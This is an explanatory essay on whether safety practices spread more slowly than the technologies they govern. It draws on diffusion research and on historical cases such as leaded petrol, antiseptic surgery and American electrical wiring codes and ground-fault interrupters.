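# Do Safety Practices Spread More Slowly Than the Technologies They Govern?

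## What does it mean for safety to spread more slowly, and how can it be measured?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology or practice among the people, firms or countries that could adopt it. Contactless payment, for example, diffused as one shop after another installed a card reader. Most research on diffusion concerns products such as seed, tractors, telephones and computers, but the same methods work for safety practices. These are the rules, devices, tests, tools and working habits meant to reduce the harm a technology does, such as fuses, seat belts, drug trials and software security updates.

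A common complaint is that safety practices arrive late. People drove cars long before they wore seat belts, and many researchers now have the same worry about AI. Whether the complaint is right depends a good deal on what we measure. "Slower" can mean that adoption starts late, rises gradually or levels off low, and the length of a delay depends on which event we measure it from.

### How things spread

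Adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve. A few enthusiasts bought smartphones early, most people followed within several years, and the holdouts gave in slowly. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted curves of this kind to American farmers' use of hybrid seed and reduced the differences between places to three numbers: when adoption begins, how steeply it climbs, and the ceiling at which it stops. One way to write the curve is

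share in year t = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, b the speed, and m the year in which adoption reaches half its ceiling.

Strictly, a safety practice spreads more slowly than its technology only if its growth rate, b, is smaller. People who say safety spreads slowly often mean instead that it has a later midpoint, m, or a lower ceiling, K. The difference matters because a practice that only starts late will eventually catch up, but one with a low ceiling never will.

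Adoption lag is the time between first use anywhere and first use by a given firm or country. Fourth-generation mobile networks (4G) opened commercially in Norway in 2009, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) estimates that they reached the average country in its sample about two years later. Penetration is the share of possible users, products or countries that have adopted something by a given date. In the survey series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), the penetration of generative AI among Americans aged 18 to 64 rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

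### Four delays

Four separate delays come between a new technology and widespread protection from its harms, and writers often treat them as one. Someone has to invent a remedy. A government, industry, or insurer has to require it. Most of the products in use then have to meet the requirement. The remedy also has to spread from the first countries that adopt it to the rest.

Leaded petrol went through all of these stages, but its remedy existed before the clinical evidence of harm. Global Issues' *End of leaded fuel use a ‘milestone for multilateralism’* (2021) dates its use in cars to 1922, when producers added a lead compound to improve engine performance. The remedy was to leave the lead out, so there was almost no wait for an invention. Green Car Reports mentions a blend of petrol and ethanol that lost out to leaded fuel in the 1930s. The evidence took 47 years, as Our World in Data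 dates the first clinical studies of toxic effects in humans to 1969. The United States began its phase-out in 1975 because lead fouled the catalytic converters that regulators were starting to require against other pollutants. The wait from remedy to rule was therefore 53 years counting from the first leaded petrol, or six counting from the clinical evidence.

American filling stations could legally sell leaded petrol until January 1996, but hardly any still did, so at most 21 years passed between the rule and near-complete use of unleaded petrol. Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely in 1986, and Algeria became the last 35 years later, in 2021. In 2002, almost all low- and middle-income countries still used the fuel. Better toxicology in the 1940s might have brought the American rule forward by decades, but by itself it would not have done much for drivers in Algeria.

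Even these dates are uncertain. Global Issues says most high-income countries had prohibited leaded petrol by the 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with a first complete ban in 1986 and legal American sales in 1995, unless partial limits count as prohibition.

Good statistics exist for only a few of these waits, including the time regulators take to write a rule. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, covers the standards that the federal workplace safety agency issued between 1981 and 2010. Each took between 15 months and 19 years to develop and issue, and the average was more than seven years. These figures exclude any years when a remedy existed but the agency had not yet started work on a rule, so the full wait from remedy to rule was presumably longer.

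### When the clock starts

Estimates of delay in medicine show why the starting date matters. People often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients, and Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, found three studies that had each arrived at that figure while timing different things. One measured the time from original research to implementation, another from a drug's discovery to its sale, and the third traced citations back through four generations of papers on newborn care, so their agreement was more or less a coincidence. Few of the 23 papers on delays in health research that Morris and colleagues reviewed were comparable with one another, and only one used implementation in practice as its endpoint.

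The choice of start date also affects the lags in the best international data. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and solar power from a laboratory cell of 1954, and get average lags of 37 and 56 years. They date 4G from its commercial launch and get an average lag of two years. Some of the difference must be real, since a phone network is easier to roll out than a new kind of car. But part of it comes from dating electric cars and solar power from early prototypes and 4G from its commercial launch.

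In *After the ChatGPT Moment*, the research group Epoch AI considers several starting points for measuring AI's spread: the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the earlier language model GPT-3, the transformer design on which both depend, and language models in general. Starting from language models in general would turn a very fast diffusion into one lasting several decades. Epoch AI argues that models from before about 2020 were too weak to be a sensible starting point, which seems right for consumer use. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) measures each technology from its first mass-market product, and on that basis generative AI has spread faster than both the personal computer and the internet. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, compared with 20% for the internet after two years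 and 20% for the personal computer after three.

Comparing how quickly safety and technology spread requires a starting date for each, and a careless or motivated writer can make a gap appear or disappear by changing those dates. No choice of dates suits every harm. Mass use is a sensible starting point when damage grows with the number of users, as with road accidents, because little harm happens earlier. If a single user could do great damage, the starting point should be when the first such user gets access, and a practice that arrives in time for mass use may still be too late.

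### Years of delay or shares covered

Suppose that a technology takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of households, and that its safety practice follows an identical curve ten years behind. The gap is always ten years, but in percentage points it changes a lot. When 10% of households have the technology, about 1% follow the practice, a gap of 9 points. Fifteen years later the figures are 75% and 25%, a gap of 50 points. After another fifteen years they are 99% and 90%, and the gap is back to 9 points. Someone who compared the shares only in the middle of this period would see a serious problem, while someone who compared them only at the beginning or end might see a minor one.

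Economists who compare countries have found that the two measures move in opposite directions. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. An earlier version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) attributed 54% of the variation in lags to differences between technologies and 18% to differences between countries, so the lag seems to depend more on the technology than on the country adopting it.

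Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended this to 25 technologies in 139 countries and separated how late a technology arrived from how little it was used. Their method assumes that the curve for a technology such as telephone lines has the same shape in every country. Late arrival shifts the curve to the right, which gives the adoption lag, and low use relative to a country's income shifts it down, which gives what they call intensity of use.

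| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Intensity of use in the average country, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Lags shrank everywhere over the two centuries, and shrank faster outside the West, by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, against 0.8% in Western countries. But relative to the West, the rest of the world tended to use newer technologies less intensively, by about 0.5% for each later year of invention. This second trend is much weaker. Year of invention accounts for only 11% of the variation in intensity, compared with about 41% of the variation in non-Western lags, and cars, an old technology, have the lowest intensity in the table. Comin and Mestieri infer arrival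 dates by modelling how each curve flattens, and only 65% of their pairs of country and technology yielded plausible and precise estimates.

Fink and colleagues have since added six newer technologies and report that the gap in intensity has closed for mobile networks, with developing economies at 135% of the rich-country level for 4G. But they measure those networks by the number of people living within range of a signal. Use apparently has not caught up, since they find an intensity of about 43% for mobile phones themselves and about 44% for the internet.

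The distinction between adoption lag and intensity also applies to safety. A rule that every country has enacted but few enforce has a short adoption lag and a low intensity, and a map of which countries have the law would not show the weak enforcement. None of the 25 technologies in the study by Comin and Mestieri is a safety practice, so their results cover only the technology side of the comparison. Still, the results give a reason to distrust any count of countries that "have" something. The same caution applies within a country. In late 2024, when 45% of working-age Americans used generative AI, it assisted between 1% and 7% of all working hours, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*.

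In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito convert gaps in use into years. They measure how many years earlier the United States used a technology as intensively as another country did in a given year. Vietnam in 1994 had as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1980, a usage lag of 14 years. The same method works for smoke alarms or security updates wherever usage data exist.

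### Why a rule takes years to reach most products

Safety rules usually apply to new products, but most products in use are older, so a required device can spread slowly even when the rule isn't delayed and everyone complies. Suppose that every new product of some kind must carry a safety device from a given date, and that owners replace one fifteenth of the products in use each year. After n years, the share with the device is 1 − (14/15)^n, which is about 29% after 5 years, 50% after 10 and 75% after 20. Reaching 90% takes more than 33 years.

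The calculation assumes that older and newer products are equally likely to be scrapped in any given year. If owners always scrapped the oldest first, coverage would reach 33% after 5 years, 67% after 10 and 100% after 15. Real car fleets age and are scrapped in their own way, so the record of how actual safety features spread is a better guide than either formula.

Coverage rises faster when the stock is growing. If the stock expands by 5% a year and all the additions carry the device, coverage after 10 years is 69% instead of 50%, because the unequipped products make up a shrinking part of a larger total. A rule introduced while a technology is still spreading therefore covers most of the stock fairly soon, even though just as many unequipped products remain in service. If the rule is introduced after the market has filled up, coverage rises only as the installed base (everything already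 in use) wears out and is replaced. Remedies that owners can add to existing products, such as a software update, can raise coverage without waiting for replacement, provided that owners add them.

### The unprotected share

The most useful single measure is probably the unprotected share, or the share of a technology's users who lack the safety practice. If T people use the technology and P of them have the practice, the unprotected share is 1 − P/T. It can be calculated without a starting date, and it reflects both late arrival and slow turnover.

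The unprotected share can mislead when the technology is growing. In the earlier example of two curves ten years apart, if only households with the technology adopt the practice, the unprotected share falls steadily from 88% to 67% to 9%. Meanwhile, the number of unprotected households per hundred rises from 9 to 50 before dropping back to 9. For the first fifteen years, a regulator could truthfully report that protection was improving even as the number of people at risk rose more than fivefold. An honest comparison should include both figures and account for how intensively people use the technology, since a household that drives every day runs more risk than one that drives only on Sundays.

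### Limits of the historical comparison

Electricity, cars, medicines and software are too few cases to establish a general law about how safety spreads. The sample is also selective, because each is a large industry that survived and acquired safety rules. Diffusion research has the same weakness. Epoch AI notes that its estimates of how fast American households adopted past technologies leave out those that never reached 70% of homes, and Comin and Mestieri assume that their 25 major technologies represent all the others.

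It is hard to know whether the selection of cases makes safety seem to spread faster or more slowly than it did. Leaving out technologies whose harms were never remedied makes it seem faster, because those delays never ended. But historians may find no struggle to write about when engineers built in protection from the start, and omitting those cases makes safety seem slower.

A decline in deaths is also an uncertain guide. Deaths per mile driven can fall because cars have better brakes, but also because roads improve, surgeons save more of the injured, or fewer people drink before driving. Counting who has adopted a given practice avoids this problem, but it cannot establish that the practice works. That requires trials, or comparisons between similar users with and without it.

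## Why might safety practices spread more slowly, and when do they not?

The best-known comparison between a capability and a safety practice comes from nineteenth-century surgery. Atul Gawande's essay *Slow Ideas* (2013) compares anaesthesia, which let surgeons operate without causing pain, with antisepsis, the killing of germs in and around a wound. A dentist demonstrated ether at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston on 16 October 1846, and a surgeon published a report on 18 November. Surgeons in Paris and London were using ether by mid-December, and it had reached most regions of the world by the following June.

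In 1867, Joseph Lister published his antiseptic method, which used carbolic acid to clean hands and wounds. At the time, infection killed as many as half of the patients who had major operations. Yet two decades later, surgeons at the same Boston hospital still washed their hands carelessly and operated in coats stiff with old blood.

### Checking the dates

General use of anaesthesia took years. A surgical report of 1847, printed in *Transactions of the Philadelphia College of Physicians* (1848), describes enthusiasm in New England and hesitation elsewhere in the United States. Surgeons in Baltimore tried ether several times and gave up. The Pennsylvania Hospital in Philadelphia had not tried it, and in 1852 a speaker in *Discussion on Anæsthesia* (1852) called it the only great hospital still refusing. By 1849, though, a reviewer in *Etherization in Surgery, with Surgical Remarks* thought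 that no surgeon could normally justify withholding anaesthetics in a severe operation. By these dates, general acceptance took three to six years. The delay is longer if counted from 1800, when the chemist Humphry Davy suggested nitrous oxide for surgery. Nothing came of his suggestion, according to *The Growth and Scope of Voluntary Hospitals in London* (1897).

Antisepsis won acceptance a little sooner than the Boston story suggests. The German surgeon Richard von Volkmann, in remarks printed as *General Acceptance of Antiseptic Methods* (1882), told an international congress that no serious opposition remained. He was an early convert and may have exaggerated, since an American army surgeon, Girard, was still complaining of Lister's adversaries in *Listerism and Another Step in Advance* (1885). Acceptance probably took 15 to 20 years, and careful practice came later than agreement in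 principle. That leaves a gap of perhaps 10 to 15 years.

Anaesthesia also led to deaths. *The Greatest of the Victorians*, a tribute to Lister, reports that hospital infections were worse in the 1860s than in the 1840s, because anaesthesia had allowed surgeons to operate more.

### Why surgeons took to ether first

Gawande gives two reasons why anaesthesia spread faster than antisepsis. Pain was visible and immediate, while germs were invisible and did their damage well after the operation. Both practices helped patients, but only anaesthesia made the surgeon's work easier. Antisepsis required tedious preparation and acid that burned the surgeon's hands.

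He rejects money as a rival explanation because a lower death rate should have attracted paying patients just as painless surgery did. He seems to dismiss it too quickly. Patients knew whether an operation had hurt, so they could demand pain relief. *Discussion on Anæsthesia* records one Edinburgh woman telling a visiting American that the city's ladies would have chloroform whether their doctors gave it to them or not. Patients could hardly demand antisepsis in the same way, because they had no means of comparing surgeons' infection rates.

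Gawande also rejects complexity as an explanation, because ether was hard to administer too. The historian Michael Worboys gives it more weight. In *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery* (2013), he argues that Lister's critics had "very good reasons" for doubt, given what surgeons then knew. Lister kept changing the method, which critics took as a sign that the earlier versions were defective. A leading surgeon in Leeds reported that his colleagues had tried it and given up, though one of them disagreed and blamed any failures on poor execution. The first reference book on the subject appeared only in 1880. *Lord Lister* (1918), a series of articles by a doctor who had trained in London in the 1870s, describes London surgeons who copied the method badly, lost patients and blamed Lister.

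Early trials of ether also failed, and one patient in Baltimore became so agitated that the surgeon had to postpone an amputation. But a surgeon who gave the wrong dose of ether usually knew within minutes and could adjust it. A surgeon who prepared a dressing badly found out days later, if at all, because some dirty wounds healed and some clean ones went bad for other reasons. Complexity probably hindered antisepsis more than ether because its users got slow and unreliable feedback.

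The surgeon's discomfort cannot explain the differences between countries, since carbolic acid burned hands in Germany as much as in England. A writer quoted in *Abstracts and Gleanings* found German surgeons united behind Lister while English surgeons followed slowly, and the method was unknown at two major Paris hospitals in 1875. Gawande says that Germany led because surgeons there had begun to think of themselves as scientists, and that young foreigners who trained with them took the habits home.

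His essay also contains a case that fits his two reasons poorly. Oral rehydration, a drink of sugar, salt and water, treats cholera, a visible and terrifying illness. In a refugee camp in 1971, it cut the death rate from the usual 30% to 3.6%. A decade later, few families used it. Mothers found it hard to make a vomiting child keep drinking, and had no reason to expect this mixture to work better than anything else they had tried. Use grew quickly after the Bangladeshi charity BRAC sent workers door to door to teach twelve million families, who mixed the drink themselves while a trainer watched.

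### Preventive innovations

Gawande quotes the sociologist Everett Rogers on the social side of diffusion but leaves out his main explanation of why some ideas spread faster than others, as the writer Scott Berkun complains in *Why Do Some Innovations Spread Slowly?* Rogers's 1983 chapter *Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption* defines a preventive innovation as a new idea that someone adopts to avoid a possible unwanted event. His examples include seat belts, insurance and inoculation. Rogers's *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002) attributes the slow spread of such innovations partly to the delay before any reward.

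Many users never see the benefit. Suppose a device prevents an accident that would otherwise happen to one user in 500 each year. After ten years, 98% of people without the device will have had no accident, and will have reason to think, from their own experience, that they were right not to bother with it.

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (2003) names five attributes that affect how fast people adopt something, and opens with a safety practice that did badly on nearly all of them. A health worker in Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of 200 families, spent two years urging housewives to boil their drinking water and persuaded eleven of them.

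Relative advantage is how much better the new thing seems than what it replaces. Boiling water was a daily chore, and its benefit was that an illness didn't happen. Compatibility is how well the new thing fits people's values, experience and needs, and Rogers considers a lack of it the main reason for the failure. Local custom associated boiled water with sickness, so healthy villagers avoided it. Complexity is how hard something is to understand or use. Boiling water was easy, but the reason for doing it was harder to accept. One woman wondered how microbes could survive in water that would drown a person.

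Trialability is how easily people can try something on a small scale. Iowa farmers planted a little hybrid corn beside their usual seed before committing to it, and could compare the two at harvest. A family could try boiling its water for a week just as easily, but couldn't tell from a healthy week whether boiling had helped. Observability is how easily other people can see the results. Neighbours can see a solar water heater on a roof, but they can't see that boiling water kept a family from catching typhoid.

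In the studies that Rogers reviewed, the five attributes explained between 49% and 87% of the variation in adoption rates. These figures should be read with caution because researchers usually asked people about an innovation after they had decided on it, so the answers may partly reflect the decision. Most respondents in the studies of relative advantage were American commercial farmers choosing ways to make money, and Rogers calls the evidence on complexity inconclusive and the evidence on trialability weak. Slow adoption is also not unique to safety practices. Rogers mentions the metric system alongside seat belts as a change that takes decades.

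Lemon juice is a difficult case for the theory because it was simple, easy to test and quick to work, yet it spread slowly. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave it to the crew of one of his four ships, who stayed healthy. On the other three, scurvy had killed 110 of 278 men by the halfway point of the voyage. The naval physician James Lind cured patients with oranges and lemons in 1747. The British navy adopted citrus in 1795, and the Board of Trade adopted it for merchant ships in 1865. Rogers points to competing remedies and Lind's low standing as reasons for the delay, and notes that the navy readily accepted new ships and guns in the same period. Another likely reason is that the sailors who got scurvy did not choose the ship's supplies.

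### Who pays and who benefits

Most of the harm that a safety practice would prevent often falls on people other than those who decide whether to adopt it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, describes how an innovation's benefits tend to come quickly and go to particular people, while its harms tend to come late and fall on the public at large.

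Suppose a filter costs a factory £100,000 and prevents £300,000 of damage, a tenth of which would fall on the factory's owner. The filter is worth having, but it saves the owner only £30,000. In general, a practice is worthwhile when H > c, where H is the harm prevented and c is the cost, but a firm that cares only about profit adopts it when sH > c, where s is the firm's share of the harm. In this example, such a firm would install the filter only if s exceeded one third.

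Competition can stop firms from adopting safety practices even when they would all gain from a safer industry. Suppose two toy makers would each earn £10 million a year, but each expects to lose £4 million in scandals unless both stop using toxic paint. Safer paint costs each maker £2 million, and one that switches alone loses another £3 million in sales to its cheaper rival. Each earns £6 million if neither switches and £8 million if both do. If only one switches, it earns £1 million and its rival earns £9 million. Each therefore earns more by keeping the toxic paint, whatever the other does, and both end up £2 million worse off than if someone had forced them to switch.

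Customers who want safety can solve this only if they can tell which products are safe. Suppose buyers would pay £30 more for a safe helmet but cannot tell which helmets are safe. If half are, a sensible buyer will pay about £15 extra for any of them. If a safe helmet costs £20 more to make, the £15 does not cover it, and a careful maker earns £20 less on each sale than a careless competitor charging the same price. Some careful makers give up, the share of safe helmets falls, and buyers will then pay even less.

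A shortage of skilled people slows adoption further. BRAC found that its teaching suffered when each worker saw twenty mothers a day, and cut the number to ten. Surgeons learned antisepsis best from someone who already practised it. But the shortage partly results from weak demand. Anaesthesia needed specialists too, and the medical profession created a new specialty to supply them, even though that doubled the number of doctors in every operation.

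### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

A rule that binds every firm removes the penalty for adopting a safety practice first, but rules take time to make. An American workplace safety standard takes more than seven years on average. The law professor Gary Marchant calls this the pacing problem. He told ASU News that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018).

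In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) attribute the gap to exponential advances in fields such as computing and biology, and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower. Marchant cites an American air pollution law that tied cities' obligations to a particular ozone standard, even though the same law told the regulator to keep updating the standard. He suggests laws that expire unless legislators renew them, compulsory reviews, and broad principles in place of detailed rules. In *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem* (2020), he concludes that no single remedy is enough and that governments will have to combine several imperfect ones.

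However, the law doesn't always fall behind fast technical change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new products often do harm in familiar ways. A regulator who understands smoke does not need to understand every new engine that produces it. In the cases it reviews, control typically came late and then caught up. Estimated annual deaths from American coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as rules tightened, though that is still a great many deaths. Catching up late is enough only when the damage is gradual and nature can recover.

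Legal delay also doesn't explain why surgeons were slow to adopt antisepsis. *The Spread of Antisepsis*, an 1888 editorial, claimed that the practice had spread "not by compulsion" but on its merits.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, identified a different obstacle in 1980: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Technology Liberation Front in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow, because people have built their businesses and habits around the technology.

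Technology Liberation Front treats the Collingridge dilemma as roughly the same as the pacing problem, but a legislature that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem and still would not know what to require of a technology whose harms nobody had discovered. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, doubted that better forecasting was the answer and preferred technologies that people could still correct after finding a mistake.

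Leaded petrol fits only part of his account. Clinical evidence came long after drivers had begun to depend on the fuel, and the American phase-out was slow and costly, but it worked.

### When safety keeps up

*Social Control of Technological Risks* counts nuclear power and civil aviation among the successes, although Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma at its worst. Fatal air accidents have declined for decades, and the United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with no projected radiation deaths. In both industries, engineers could build several layers of protection into the equipment, a few competent organisations operated it, and almost everyone agreed that the risks needed controlling. But nuclear technology did not guarantee precaution, which kept pace where people insisted on it. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had a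 dangerous design and poorly trained operators, and its failure in 1986 is expected to cause about 4,000 deaths from cancer.

Safety can also be built into a product or decided by an authority, so that each user doesn't have to choose it separately. Factory-made packets of rehydration salts, which spread in Bangladesh after BRAC's campaign, spare parents from measuring the salt. Rogers's 1983 chapter reports that American cities were faster to add fluoride to their water to protect teeth when a mayor or city manager decided than when residents voted. In an extreme case, the navy took almost two centuries to begin using citrus, which then, by Rogers's account, ended scurvy in the fleet at once. On the S-shaped curve, this adoption had a very late midpoint and a very steep slope.

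Insurers and governments can give firms a reason to take precautions. An insurer that covers fires pays for losses that a careless builder would otherwise leave to someone else, so it has reason to demand precautions, as fire insurers did with electrical wiring. Governments can go further and make safety a condition of sale, as they do with medicines that need approval before they are sold. Either arrangement also makes a firm less likely to lose business by taking precautions, because its rivals face the same demand.

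These levers can fail or even slow adoption. *Lord Lister* recounts that London medical students avoided antisepsis because the examiners who controlled entry to the profession despised it and might fail them for it. Rogers found that paying people to adopt a practice increases the number of adopters, but that those who adopt for the reward have less reason to continue.

### Four predictions

The histories of electricity, cars, medicines and software can test four predictions about the conditions under which safety practices spread quickly. These conditions often occur together. For example, a device may be built into every new product because a regulator required it. The most informative cases are therefore those in which one condition changed while the others stayed much the same. Speed here means how steeply adoption rises once a condition holds, which may be long after the first injuries.

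1. Practices spread fast when the adopter gains. A precaution that saves its user money or trouble should outpace one that mainly protects strangers. Rapid voluntary adoption of a costly practice with no benefit to the adopter would count against this.
2. Practices spread fast when they are built in by default. Protection that comes with the product should reach more users than equally effective protection that they have to choose, install or remember. It will still miss older products until owners replace or update them.
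3. Practices spread fast when compliance is visible. If a buyer, inspector or insurer can easily check for a precaution, firms should adopt it sooner than one that only an expert can verify. The prediction fails if hidden practices spread just as quickly under similar rules.
4. Practices spread fast when someone can refuse market access. Adoption should rise sharply once a regulator, large customer or other gatekeeper turns away products without the practice, and should stay low where sellers can ignore the refusal or go elsewhere.

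## Did electrical safety rules keep up with electricity?

American insurers wrote their first rules for electric wiring in 1881, a year before the country's first commercial power station opened. By the time most homes had electricity, a national wiring code was decades old. Protection against electric shock has spread much more slowly. The main household device for preventing shocks was not required until around 1970, and then only in new homes. Tens of millions of homes still lack it.

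### The insurers' first rules

Early electric lights were either incandescent bulbs, which glowed inside sealed glass, or arc lamps, which made a much brighter light from a current jumping between two carbon rods and could drop burning fragments. The wires to either kind could start a fire if they overheated or touched metal. On 5 May 1881 the New York Post's *Fire from Electric Wires* reported an accident that had alarmed insurance men. The next day Thomas Edison assured the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire", in a letter quoted in *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. He was overstating his case, since several of his early inventions were meant to stop excess current from causing fires.

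Insurers had reason to doubt him. According to *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021), a group of New England insurers reported electrical fires in 23 of its 65 mills, more than a third. The 65 were presumably only the mills with electric light, since such a large group would have insured more mills than that. Earley doesn't date the count, but *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* reports at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of 1881, and these are probably the same fires.

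The rules of 19 October 1881, reproduced in the New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"*, fit on a single page. Wires needed a double coat of insulation and 50% more conductivity than the lamps required, which kept the wires cooler. Installers had to space them at least 2½ inches apart for incandescent lights and 8 inches for arc lights, and leave them where an insurance surveyor could easily inspect them. Arc lamps needed glass globes closed at the bottom to catch sparks. A building that took its current from outside needed a switch where the current entered. Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply for permission, enclosing an electrician's certificate and three feet of the wire.

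Insurers had their own money at stake, could check the work, and could presumably refuse to cover a building that failed inspection. These are three of the conditions that should make a safety practice spread quickly, and because all three were present from the start, it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

The electrical companies offered little resistance. Edison and his associates helped the insurers study the problem. Edison Electric Light Co's *Bulletin #1*, from January 1882, complained that fires from arc lamps had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people", but predicted that the New York rules would become national. Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in New York that September with 59 customers, nearly eleven months after the insurers adopted their rules.

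### From five codes to one

Other insurers wrote their own rules, and by 1896 the United States had five incompatible electrical codes. Earley explains that this made it hard to design products or train electricians for a national market. Frequent rule changes were also expensive. At the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules in March 1896, the president of the power companies' association complained that the companies often had to throw out large stocks of material that the rules no longer allowed.

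The two industries had nearly solved this five years earlier. In August 1890, electrical companies met representatives of a hundred or more insurers at Cape May, New Jersey, and set up a joint bureau to write one code. Insurance associations across the country generally accepted the result. But the bureau's president never called another meeting, the insurers went on amending the rules without the electrical companies, and several codes grew out of the first. This account comes from William Brophy, who spoke for the electrical side, but a Philadelphia insurance man who had been at Cape May supported it.

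When the 1896 conference tried again, its committee combined what it considered the best requirements from the five American codes and from German and English rules, then sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe. The participants did not want the strictest possible code. One warned that if people stopped putting in electric wire, "there will be no money to pay insurance premiums", and blamed London's Board of Trade for holding the business back with overly conservative rules.

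The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*, published in 1897, required electricians to treat every wire as bare, however good its insulation. It set a maximum current for each thickness of wire, such as 12 amperes for the thinnest rubber-covered wire normally allowed indoors. It required constant-voltage generators to have fuses, which melt and break the circuit when too much current flows. Installers had to solder every joint, run wires through walls in insulating tubes, and keep wires an inch away from gas pipes. Inspectors could permit some exceptions in writing.

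The insurers couldn't make the code law, so they worked through contracts and approved products. In 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies advised mill owners to write the code into every wiring contract and to accept only fittings on a list the insurers revised each quarter. With such a list, an inspector could check a switch by name instead of taking it apart. Testing made these lists possible. William Merrill, an electrical inspector, was called to Chicago's 1893 world's fair, where the cloth facade of an electrical display kept catching fire. He soon founded Underwriters Laboratories, which developed standards and tests for electrical equipment.

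### How many homes had electricity

The census first asked about electric lighting in 1940, so the table's earlier figures are estimates from other sources. Those for 1907 and 1920 are from *The System Builders*, a set of course slides, and those for 1910 and 1930 are from Scientific American's *The Science and Art of Electricity, 1914*. The last two figures are from the Census Bureau's *History and the Census* and *United States Summary*.

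| Year | Share of US homes with electricity | Years since the national code |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 8% | 10 |
| 1910 | 10% | 13 |
| 1920 | 34.7% | 23 |
| 1930 | about 70% | 33 |
| 1940 | 78.7% | 43 |
| 1950 | 94.0% | 53 |

The figure for 1930 may be a little high, since another estimate is 67% for 1932. Still, the code was ten years old when fewer than one home in ten had electricity, and at least two decades old before half of them did. The gap was longer on farms, where 22.3% of dwellings still had no electric lights in 1950.

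So the written rules did not lag behind mass use. It is harder to establish whether electricians followed them, because these figures include badly wired homes as well as good ones. Most inspectors in the 1890s worked for insurers, and government inspectors were rare. The code has legal force only where a state or local government adopts it. Skilled labour may also have been short. The Census Bureau counted 77% more electricians in 1920 than in 1910, while the share of homes with electricity more than tripled.

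### The device that came late

The insurers had designed their rules to prevent fires, though insulation and spacing also prevent some shocks. A fuse does little to protect someone who touches a live wire, because an ordinary American household circuit can carry 15 amperes before its fuse melts, and a small fraction of one ampere can kill.

A ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI) detects current leaking from a circuit. In a healthy circuit, all the current that flows out to an appliance flows back. But if a bare wire inside a toaster touches the metal case, and someone touches the case and a tap at the same time, some of the current returns through that person's body and the plumbing. *What Is a GFCI?*, a fact sheet from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, explains that the device constantly compares the outgoing and returning currents. If they differ by as little as 0.006 amperes,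 it cuts the power before the shock can affect the heartbeat.

The American engineer Charles Dalziel developed a household version of the ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI) in the early 1960s, about eighty years after the Pearl Street power station opened. The national code required GFCIs for underwater pool lights from 1968, outdoor sockets from 1971 and bathroom sockets from 1975. The outdoor date comes from ESFI, an American electrical safety foundation, while CPSC gives 1973 as the year the requirement took effect. Most of the delay up to this point came before the invention, and the rules followed seven to fourteen years after it, depending on the location.

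Reaching existing homes has taken far longer. ESFI publishes yearly estimates of homes with some GFCI protection alongside the number of people electrocuted.

| Year | Homes with GFCI protection (millions) | Electrocutions in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 13.0 | 1,224 |
| 1980 | 21.3 | 1,095 |
| 1990 | 36.0 | 670 |
| 2000 | 49.5 | 400 |
| 2010 | 64.3 | 280 |
| 2020 | 74.5 | 249 |

The first figure looks high, given that the code had required the device outdoors for four years at most. ESFI does not explain its method. The later figures rise by about 1.4 million homes a year on average, without the steep middle section of an S-shaped curve.

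### Why old houses stay unprotected

The code typically applies only to new buildings and major renovations, so homes mostly gain protection when they are built, and houses last much longer than cars or appliances. ESFI's estimates fit this pattern, with about 2 million homes gaining protection in 2006 but fewer than 600,000 in 2011, after American house-building had collapsed. The estimates would be weak evidence, though, if ESFI derived them from construction figures.

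Owners of older houses can add a GFCI without rewiring. One type replaces an ordinary socket, including the old two-slot kind with no earth connection, and a portable type plugs in. Yet the CPSC estimates, according to ESFI, that half of American homes predate the device and that 43 million may still have no protection. If those figures and the 74.5 million protected homes all describe roughly the same period, there are about 59 million older homes, and only about 16 million of them, roughly a quarter, have gained a GFCI in half a century. Some of those probably got one because the code required it during a renovation.

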